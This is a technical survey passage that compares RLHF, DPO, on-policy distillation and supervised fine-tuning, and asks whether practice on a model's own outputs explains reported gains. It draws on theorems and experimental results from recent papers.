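On-policy distillation is itself close to reinforcement learning. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that with reverse KL, its usual gradient is a form of REINFORCE in which each token the student writes earns

log T(token) − log S(token) − 1

The −1 has no effect on average, for the same reason that the extra term in linear SPIN cancels. The rest is a reward for each token, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. This reward uses no human preferences or correct answers, but the teacher's probabilities provide much more information than a fixed set of demonstrations. A gain from on-policy distillation therefore doesn't show what practice would achieve with the demonstrations alone.

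This reward can also favor worse responses over better ones. Di and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that when student and teacher differ too much, wrong responses sometimes earn a higher average reward per token than correct ones. Other reports describe teachers that reinforce repetitive text once the student has started repeating itself. Differences in how the two models divide text into tokens can also lower the reward for good responses.

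Di and colleagues also analyze forward KL for a student with several teachers. With forward KL, the best possible student averages the teachers' probabilities for each complete response, whereas reverse KL produces their rescaled geometric mean. Neither result depends on who wrote the training prefixes.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers. An expert teacher assigns 99.1 percent probability to the right one and 0.1 percent to each wrong one, while a second teacher assigns 10 percent to every answer. If the two teachers are weighted equally, a student trained with forward KL gives the right answer 55 percent of the time, and a student trained with reverse KL gives it 78 percent of the time. Reverse KL gives the confident teacher more influence, which could help a student keep what it has learned from an expert when other teachers are uninformative.

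A misleading teacher, unlike the ignorant one, gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally among the wrong answers. When it replaces the ignorant teacher, the forward-KL student still gives the right answer about half the time, but the reverse-KL student gives it only 1 percent of the time. Under reverse KL, a single teacher that nearly rules out the right answer can therefore suppress it, even when the expert is confident.

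Di and colleagues treat the student's starting point as another teacher, so their analysis can also apply when there is only one external teacher. In that case, reverse KL would make it hard for a student to adopt behavior to which it initially assigns almost no probability. Piskorz and colleagues found something similar when they told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own responses with reverse KL mostly continued to write in English, while students trained with any other combination of prefix source and KL direction switched to Spanish almost completely. This resistance to switching is useful if the Spanish is an accident of the teacher's style, but it is a drawback if the student is supposed to learn Spanish.

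### Corrections close to the student's own text

An alternative is to give the student complete correct answers that stay close to what it would write. In *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model made the smallest edit that would turn a student's failed attempt into a correct solution. The student then learned to prefer the edited passages to its own. The paper's regret bound grows linearly with the horizon when the edit is minimal, as for DAgger, and quadratically when the edit replaces the whole answer, as for behavior cloning.

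Deshmukh and colleagues found that the size of the edits clearly affected retention in experiments with Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The students' retention score, which measures accuracy on problems outside the training set, was 0.916 with minimal corrections and 0.744 with standard reference solutions instead. Piskorz and colleagues, by contrast, found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on who wrote the responses. The two studies used different losses and tasks. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained only on problems where the student had failed all 16 attempts, so the reference solutions may have been especially unlike what the student would write.

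*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* applies a similar idea to agents that operate websites. A teacher finds the first mistake in a failed attempt and rewrites the later steps in the student's style. This raised the success rate by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over several other training methods, including behavior cloning. Like the previous method, it checks the final result to decide which attempts failed. In both cases, the gains can't be credited to practice alone, because the student also benefits from information about which of its outputs were wrong, as it would in reinforcement learning.

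## Is practice on its own outputs the reason RLHF beats supervised training?

Sun extends DAgger's advantage over behavior cloning to RLHF by analogy, although RLHF replaces the expert's answers with a learned score for each response.

### What remains of DAgger's guarantee

DAgger's bound, μHε, needs a low rate of disagreement with the expert at the learner's own prefixes. A score for a whole response doesn't reveal that rate, so the bound does not carry over to RLHF. We can derive a different one. Let J be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ its average score from the reward model. If π̂ is the trained policy and π* is any policy we want to compare it with, then

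J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the better policy, the second is how far training falls short of the highest available score, and the third is how much the reward model overrates what the trained policy writes. If each is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained policy is at most 0.15 worse than the better policy, however long its responses are.

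The third bracket is the hardest to control. The reward model learned from people's judgments of earlier models' responses, and reinforcement learning favors new responses that it scores too highly. Its average error on the new text can be up to C times its error on the judged text, where C is the largest factor by which training has raised the probability of any response. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token of a 100-token response becomes 5 percent more likely, the response becomes about 130 times more likely. RLHF gives the policy practice on its own text, but the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data. The penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

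### What preferences add without practice

If a model has no exposure bias and writes summaries exactly as well as people do, the better of two of its summaries, as picked by a perfect judge, beats a new human summary two times out of three. With N summaries to choose from, the chance is N/(N+1), because each of the N + 1 summaries, including the human one, is equally likely to be the best. Choosing between two could therefore produce a higher win rate than the 61 percent that Stiennon and colleagues reported, although their reward model was not a perfect judge.

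Preference data also show the model what to avoid. SFT lowers the probability of a bad response only indirectly, by raising that of the examples, whereas a comparison includes a response that people rejected. A model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make, and Fahim Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference training should use flawed responses written by the model itself.

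To separate these benefits from practice, we need a method that learns from the same preferences without writing anything. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. If any policy were available, the best one under the RLHF objective would be

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward that a policy implies, β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO uses this implied reward in the ordinary reward-model loss and adjusts the language model directly:

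−log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)])

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In the online version, the model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the model trains on those comparisons with the same loss. Another useful method to compare is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a reward model picks one to show the user, but the model that writes them doesn't change.

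| Method | Preference data | Separate reward model | Training on its own new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | No |
| Offline DPO | Yes | No | No |
| Best-of-N | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When practice should change nothing

Swamy and colleagues proved that offline and online preference training can end at exactly the same policy. Their first theorem leaves out the starting model and rewards entropy instead, so that the policy keeps its responses varied. It assumes perfect optimization and equally expressive reward models and policies. This means that every available reward function is the total log-probability of a response under some available policy, and every such total is an available reward function. The proof takes three steps:

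1. Offline training and reward-model training minimize the same loss over the same functions. The best reward model is therefore r̂(y) = log π̂(y), where π̂ is the best offline policy.
2. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus finds the available policy closest, in reverse KL, to the distribution proportional to exp(r̂(y)).
3. Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), that distribution is the offline policy itself, and reinforcement learning returns it.

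Suppose there are only two possible summaries, and people prefer A to B three times out of four. The reward model learns r(A) − r(B) = log 3, and reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus then trains the policy to write A 75 percent of the time. Offline training sets log π(A) − log π(B) to log 3, so the policy also writes A 75 percent of the time.

This theorem holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few of the possible responses. A second theorem adds the starting model back and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same result. It assumes that the model being trained can represent the policies that are best among all possible policies.

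The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling new responses and scoring them with that reward model adds no information about those preferences. In principle, a sufficiently powerful computer could work out the best policy for a reward model without sampling. This limit doesn't apply to fresh human judgments or to unit tests run on new code, because both bring in information from outside the original data.

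### Online against offline training

In practice online training does better, and Swamy and colleagues tried to find out why. They used the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, with about 93,000 comparisons for preference training, and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the offline policy started from the same SFT model and trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Offline and online training used the same optimizer and settings.

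GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online training that started from the SFT model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than that of offline training, and the gap was about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been trained offline, without any new human data. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, which leaves little room for mistakes to compound, so compounding error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

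Yunhao Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves unclear how such responses help, since the reward model that scores them was trained on the old data.

Yuda Song and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism in the same year. They proved that offline methods need comparisons covering more of the possible responses. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the data only compare A with B. The offline loss is the same for these two policies:

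| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Second | 9% | 1% | 90% |

Under both policies, A is nine times as likely as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. If C is a terrible answer, the second policy is terrible too. A model that practices on its own outputs will write C, and a good reward model will give C a low score. Practice can therefore help even when answers are one token long and errors can't compound.

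Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. In earlier studies, adding a penalty for drift, measured on the model's own samples, didn't bring DPO fully up to the level of online methods. Swamy and colleagues used the same form of regularization in both their online and offline runs.

Online training may work better because it is an easier optimization problem, as Shusheng Xu and colleagues have argued. Extra samples can help a learner even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training, but the win rate barely changed.

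They also asked whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online training still improved the offline policy, so varied data weren't necessary for a gain. However, online training from the SFT model now only matched offline training, which suggests that part of the original gap came from who wrote the responses.

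The last of these explanations comes from Tajwar and colleagues, who argue that online methods do better when the highest-scoring responses lie outside the preference data. That would require reward models to score unfamiliar text more accurately than policies do. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out human preferences better than the rewards implied by policies did, and also picked better summaries in best-of-N tests. These results don't explain why two networks with nearly the same architecture and data should differ.

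### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor explaining RLHF's advantage by a generation-verification gap, meaning that learning to judge outputs well is easier than learning to write them well. To check a route through a maze, for example, we only need to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce routes from any starting point, we need to know the right turn at every junction.

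If reward models and policies are equally expressive, there are as many possible reward models as policies, so the number of candidates can't explain why learning a reward model would need less data. The explanation relies instead on neural networks' tendency to find simple functions from few examples. Preference training first finds a simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while offline training searches all policies. DPO still faces the harder problem even though its policy also serves as a reward model, because the policy has to assign each next token a value that reflects everything that could follow it.

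This explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The reward model adds no information, but the two-stage method rules out many complicated policies that happen to fit the limited data. With unlimited comparisons, its advantage should disappear.

There is some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at best-of-N selection as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. The team then tried to remove the gap in two ways:

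- They limited summaries to two words, so that writing became almost as easy as judging. Online training then improved the win rate by at most about 1 percent.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary. A judge then needs to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement over offline training.

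The two-word test doesn't distinguish this explanation from exposure bias, because a model that writes at most five tokens has almost no prefix of its own to continue. The ROUGE-L test is more informative, since the summaries were their usual length and practice still failed to help. But a reward model that has to predict the wording of a summary it isn't given may be inaccurate, and practice against an inaccurate reward shouldn't help under any of these explanations. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis.

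Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model's implied reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even when training has made the model barely more likely to produce correct answers. The implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Scoring correct answers above wrong ones by a margin δ requires raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the starting model is correct once in a million attempts and δ equals β, the trained model can rank answers perfectly while being correct fewer than three times in a million.

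One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is generally much harder than checking one. A 1-billion-parameter model never generated a valid route itself, but its implied reward distinguished valid from invalid routes on new networks with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model.

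Razin and colleagues argue that implied rewards are weak because they depend on particular words. In one test, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. When the team paraphrased the responses, ordinary reward models remained 100 percent accurate, but implied rewards fell to about 2 percent. With models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data, ordinary reward models were again better on familiar kinds of text and on paraphrases and translations. Implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

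These results offer a different reason why reward models judge answers better than policies do, but they don't rule out a generation-verification gap. They also show how offline training could fail, since a policy can learn to rank every pair correctly while still rarely producing good answers. Practice on its own outputs wouldn't help the model much with the Hamiltonian cycles either, because it would almost never write a valid route that could be rewarded.

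### When the reward model falls short

The equivalence theorems no longer apply when reward models and policies have different limits. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization:

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | RLHF and DPO tie |
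| True reward but not best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| Best policy but not true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, with matching limits | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

In the second case, online DPO sometimes still does worse than RLHF, even though it practices on its own outputs and receives new human comparisons. RLHF's advantage there comes from learning the reward first. In the third case, using a reward model can only make performance worse.

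Shi and colleagues also constructed a task in which learning the reward first takes less data, even though both methods could represent the right answer. The true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted with only a few features can reduce its error to about k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log(d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. This supports the idea that a simple reward is easier to learn than a policy, but the low error depends on a method that explicitly limits the number of features. A more convenient method has an error bound of about √(k log(d)/n), which in this example is below d/n only with fewer than about 14,500 comparisons.

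### A gap that grows with length for another reason

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that an advantage that increases with length can have a cause other than compounding error. They compared learners that copy n expert solutions with learners that receive scores for n of the starting model's solutions. Each model may write up to H tokens and earns a point for every token left once it has reached the correct answer. If it reaches the answer at token 300 of 1,000, it earns about 700 points.

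Copying an expert is hard when its solutions vary. One solution may go straight to the answer, while another tries several wrong approaches first. Setlur and colleagues measure this variation with σ, which comes from Foster and colleagues' bound and describes how much the expert's reward depends on its own random choices. In the worst case, any method that only copies the expert loses reward of order σ/√n. If σ grows in proportion to H, the loss is of order H/√n.

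An expert who chooses at random between a short and a long route illustrates why learning from scores can beat imitation. From n examples, an imitator can estimate how often the expert takes each route only to within about 1/√n. Since the routes' scores can differ by up to H points, this error can lower its average score by up to about H/√n. A learner with scores can find a good route and keep using it, without matching the expert's frequencies. Its loss is at most of order H/(cn), where c is the chance that the starting model writes a solution sufficiently better than its own average. With H = n = 10,000 and a constant c, the two losses are on the order of 100 points and 1 point.

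This gap can appear even if no early mistake causes a later one. For a fixed number of examples, it grows in proportion to H, not quadratically. The maximum reward also grows in proportion to H, so the gap the theorem predicts is about 1/√n of the maximum at any length. The proof assumes only that the expert's solutions vary and that the starting model produces good ones often enough, not that judging is easier than writing.

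The team tested this on math problems with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared SFT with best-of-N sampling, in which a verifier trained to recognize correct solutions picks one of several attempts. With about 16,000 training examples, best-of-N used test-time compute eight times as efficiently as SFT. Best-of-N never trains the model that generates the solutions on its own outputs, so such training can't explain the gain.

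However, the best-of-N responses were short, while the SFT model wrote a long series of attempts, so compounding error could have contributed. The team had also made the SFT examples by joining a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one, which increased the variation that is harmful according to the theory. When the team sorted the problems by σ, SFT did better where solutions varied little, and best-of-N did better where they varied a lot. The theory predicts this pattern, but compounding error does not obviously explain it.

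Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on a synthetic task, in which a GPT-2 model had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT grew with the number of tokens allowed. When the team reduced the variation in the starting model's solutions, SFT could outperform reinforcement learning, mainly because the learned verifier had become less accurate.

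### Staying close to the starting model

Practice could also help a model keep what it already knows. Shenfeld et al. and Howard Chen et al. argued in 2025 that training on a model's own outputs changes it less and so causes less forgetting. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question correctly in digits 40 percent of the time and correctly in Roman numerals once in a thousand attempts. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and changes nothing else, the KL divergence from the starting model is about log(1/0.4), or 0.9. If SFT trains the model to always give the correct answer in Roman numerals, the divergence is log(1,000), or about 6.9. Both models now answer correctly, but SFT has changed the model much more.

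The example depends on SFT data that differ from the model's own writing, and developers can choose data that are closer to it. In distillation experiments, Piskorz and colleagues also found that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the responses did. Even where practice reduces forgetting, the benefit should appear mainly on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, so reduced forgetting is a poor explanation for the 10-to-12-point advantage in summarization, which both the online and offline models had trained on.

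## Do the reported gains appear where the theory predicts, and do they hold up?

If compounding error explains why RLHF beats SFT, RLHF's advantage should be largest where an SFT model is most likely to go wrong on its own text. This gives five predictions:

1. The advantage should grow with output length. In the earlier comparison of a learner that never recovers with one that recovers at once, the gap rises from about 0.5 percent of the tokens in a 10-token answer to 37 percent at 1,000.
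2. It should be larger on unfamiliar prompts, where first mistakes are more common.
3. It should be larger when the demonstrations contain many mistakes, since recordings of a noisy expert may rarely show the right behavior.
4. It should be larger when the demonstrations are too complex for the model to copy.
5. It should shrink when developers run SFT on the model's own answers after removing the bad ones, because the prefixes in training then resemble those in use.

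A gap that grows with length would not by itself confirm the first prediction, because the gap can grow even when errors don't compound. Suppose one model makes a fatal error once in 1,000 tokens and another once in 2,000, and errors don't make later errors more likely. Their success rates are 90 and 95 percent on 100-token answers, but 37 and 61 percent on 1,000-token answers. The gap widens fivefold although neither model's error rate changes. Evidence of compounding would be a per-token error rate that rises with length, and rises more after SFT than after RLHF.

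### Summaries and instructions

OpenAI's early results on summarization and InstructGPT can't test these predictions. The win rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether the advantage depends on length or on how unfamiliar the prompt is.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested the prediction that unfamiliar prompts hurt SFT more than RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, once by SFT and once by RLHF, and tested both versions on Reddit posts and on news articles. GPT-4 chose between each summary and a human-written reference. If the prediction is right, SFT should have the larger generalization gap, which is the drop in a model's win rate from familiar to unfamiliar inputs.

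RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on both kinds of text, but its lead was about the same on each. Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model beat RLHF on both, so in this experiment using a reward model to choose among outputs gave at least as large a gain as RL training.

The results differed for instruction following. The team used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for studying human feedback, and RLHF beat best-of-16. On one unfamiliar set of instructions, the gaps of SFT and RLHF were again similar, although RLHF's win rate against SFT in direct comparisons rose by about 3.5 percent. RLHF held up much better than SFT on a harder set of requests with several linked parts, such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining how it ended and discussing its significance today. The prompt used to generate these tasks specified answers of under 100 words, so they test unfamiliar instructions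 more than long outputs.

GPT-4's judgments also call for some caution. Two people checked them by judging the summaries of 25 inputs from each dataset. On the news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24 percent of the time and the SFT summary above it 8 percent of the time. The two people preferred each model's summary to the reference 30 percent of the time. With only 25 articles, the difference between the models is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, so a real advantage could have gone unnoticed.

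Kirk and colleagues found one effect that better imitation doesn't explain. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the summaries varied. RLHF summaries of the same text were far more alike than SFT summaries, in wording and in meaning. If a model had only learned to copy its demonstrators more faithfully on its own prefixes, its output would be about as varied as theirs. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further instead of restoring it, and win rates generally fell too.

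### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report the most striking gap on unfamiliar prompts. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training ("north", "northeast") and relative ones in the test ("left", "slightly right"). Each prompt included the current rule.

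The reward came from a program that checked the answers, so this was not RLHF. The table gives results under the new rule. Card scores are the share of games solved, and navigation scores are accuracy per step.

| Task | Before training on the old rule | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
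| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Most of each gap comes from the harm SFT did rather than from improvement under reinforcement learning. Compounding error is unlikely to have caused that harm, because accuracy fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent even on single steps. The fall suggests that the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. If every training example answers with a compass direction, a model can fit the data perfectly without using the rule, and it will then fail at the first step when the rule changes.

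The model trained by reinforcement learning also received more help, because after a wrong answer the checking program returned a message and the model could try again. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more rounds of revision improved results on new rules, but each extra round also gave the model new information from outside.

### Giving SFT better data

Several later studies attribute SFT's poor results to its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning on new variants of a task if its training data are suitable, and attributes many reported failures to restricted data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that comparisons often fail to separate differences in optimization, data and the starting model's ability. Many comparisons also measure whether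 a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from whether it acquires new ones.

Reinforcement learning can also select its own data, a point that Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, make for models that handle both images and text. A common algorithm called GRPO shows how this works. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the weight

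A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes eight answers, the chance that the problem contributes anything is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This probability is 99 percent for a problem that the model solves half the time, but 8 percent for one that it solves 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. GRPO therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on every example it receives. Lu and colleagues propose filtering SFT's data to close the gap.

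Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and SFT on more equal terms. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used eight answers to each problem, whereas SFT in such comparisons usually gets one, so they also ran SFT on as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, including the wrong ones.

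| Training | SFT examples | Average on the twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem from a larger model | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, matched number of answers from the larger model | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, matched number of answers from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
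| SFT, matched number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT caught up with reinforcement learning when it had enough answers of the right kind. Its lead of 0.6 points in the last row is about the size of the statistical error, so these results support a tie. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 42.5 with reinforcement learning and 42.6 with the best SFT mixture. Hou and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

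More computing time doesn't explain why SFT caught up, because results on the twelve tasks were worse when Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers until the total training matched. They attribute the benefit of more answers to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the method in each answer. With one answer per problem, 101 methods appeared often enough to count, and with eight answers, 132 did.

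Part of the original gap may also come from how answers were scored. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tasks, offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score about 10 percent. The model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 percent, probably because it often failed to give its answer in the form the grader expected. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ together account for nearly three-quarters of the gap between this model and the one trained with reinforcement learning. On the other ten tasks, the fine-tuned model averages 41.7 and the reinforcement learning model averages 44.7.

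Hou and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can generalize better than SFT in a setting where errors cannot compound because the model gives its whole answer in one step. They study a simplified transformer on questions that each have many correct answers, with SFT examples that mostly show the same one. SFT learns the common answer, while reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer, so the model learns them all equally. When a new prompt makes only a rare answer correct, reinforcement learning succeeds and SFT fails.

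### SFT on filtered outputs

SFT's catch-up fits the prediction about filtered outputs, at least loosely. The best data came from a version of the same model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its text was probably closer to the student's own than the larger model's text was. The student caught up by teacher forcing alone, so it didn't need to practice generating text during training once suitable data was available, though reinforcement learning was needed to produce the model that wrote that data.

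This agreement is weak support for compounding error, because SFT on filtered outputs is nearly a form of reinforcement learning. For a reward r, REINFORCE follows the gradient

∇ E[r(y)] = E[r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

where the average runs over answers y that the model writes. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers drop out. Each correct answer contributes ∇ log π(y | x), which is exactly what SFT on that answer would contribute. The first update is therefore the same for both methods. They separate later because reinforcement learning draws new answers from the updated model, while SFT keeps using the old ones.

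The number of answers per problem matters in this comparison. Suppose a model solves one problem in seven of eight attempts and another in one of eight. REINFORCE gives the first problem seven times as much weight as the second, while SFT with one correct answer per problem weights them equally. In an intermediate condition, Hou and colleagues ran SFT on as many correct answers to each problem as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,600 in all. This restores the weighting, and SFT then finished only slightly behind reinforcement learning on the twelve tasks.

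*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) moves SFT in a similar direction by changing the loss to give less weight to examples the model predicts poorly. This reduces the influence of text unlike the model's own.

### Noise and capacity

The comparison by Hou and colleagues also gives indirect evidence about noisy demonstrations. In the condition with matched numbers, 71 percent of the SFT examples ended in a wrong answer, yet SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. When the team replaced about 10,000 of these examples with new correct answers, the average barely moved, from 43.7 to 43.4. But a wrong final answer is a mild kind of noise. Two language models checked a sample of these examples and judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82 and 91 percent of cases. A proper test would vary the rate of mistakes while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed.

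There is less evidence about demonstrations beyond a model's capacity. Chaudhari and colleagues noted in 2024 that the literature lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT change with model size. In Hou and colleagues' study, SFT on the larger model's answers produced worse results outside mathematics, consistent with this prediction. But with one answer per problem, it averaged 50.3 on mathematics tests, close to reinforcement learning's 50.9. If the student had been unable to copy the larger model's reasoning, its mathematics scores should have been worse too.

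Kirk and colleagues describe a rival hypothesis from Yoav Goldberg that also concerns demonstrations containing knowledge the model lacks. SFT can train a model to state facts that its own knowledge doesn't support, which may teach it to make things up. RLHF doesn't require the model to make any particular statement. If the hypothesis is right, RLHF's advantage would be larger when demonstrators know more than the model, even in single-sentence answers.

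The table compares all five predictions with the evidence.

| RLHF's advantage over SFT should… | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grow with output length | Kirk and colleagues and Hou and colleagues did not vary length. In Setlur and colleagues' synthetic task it grew with the token limit, but their theory attributes this to varied demonstrations. | Not tested for RLHF in these studies |
| Be larger on unfamiliar prompts | Clearly so on one of three shifts in Kirk and colleagues, and on all rule changes in Chu and colleagues. It disappeared with matched data in Hou and colleagues. | Mixed |
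| Be larger with noisy demonstrations | SFT tied with reinforcement learning although most of its examples had wrong answers. | No controlled test in these studies |
| Be larger when demonstrations exceed the model's capacity | A larger model's answers transferred poorly to other subjects, but the student learned the mathematics well. | No controlled test in these studies |
| Shrink when SFT uses filtered outputs of the model | The gap fell from 8.9 points with the larger model's answers to 0.1 with many answers from the RL-trained model. | Supported, though other explanations predict it too |

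### Unequal information and weak baselines

Most comparisons between RLHF and SFT give RLHF more to learn from. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, report that when developers can train a reliable reward model, they commonly run SFT first and reinforcement learning second, so the usual comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by more training. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment, the SFT data came from a set of about 120,000 posts with summaries. The RLHF model started from the SFT model, and its training also used about 64,000 human comparisons.

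A fairer baseline would at least fine-tune on the preferred summary in each comparison. Offline DPO also uses the rejected summary. Online training still beat offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, so extra preference data can't explain the whole advantage. Another way to equalize the two methods is to give them the same budget. Raghavendra summarizes research on how to divide a fixed budget between supervised and preference-based training in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*.

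The supervised baseline may be poor, and better examples might improve it as much as a reward model would. Chu and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 study, as evidence that SFT mainly teaches a model the desired format and relies on abilities from pretraining. If so, a small set of excellent examples could be enough. Hou and colleagues cite two examples from reasoning, s1 and LIMO, which used 1,000 and 817 examples. Both suggest that a larger set of uneven examples can make SFT look worse than it is, though neither shows that SFT equals RLHF in general.

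In Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, an SFT model trained on carefully written examples scores close to later RLHF versions on Meta's own reward model. Even if the demonstrations were already excellent, RLHF's remaining gain could have come from the preference data rather than from reducing exposure bias. Small differences in reward can also be important. With the logistic loss commonly used to train reward models, a difference of 0.5 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 62 percent of the time, and a difference of 1 means 73 percent.

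### Longer answers look better

RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets and concluded that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer. Some of its apparent gains may therefore come from a bias that the reward model and the final judge share. Stiennon and colleagues found that RLHF stayed ahead after they corrected for length, but that result applies only to their summaries.

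In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the models, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the answers. They then use it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. Suppose an RLHF model wins 65 percent of comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning). If the regression attributes 0.4 of the 0.62 to length, 0.22 remains, and the corrected win rate is 55 percent.

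Correcting for length with a regression can also remove real improvements. An answer may be longer because it covers a point that the other answer missed, and the regression can't easily separate that from padding.

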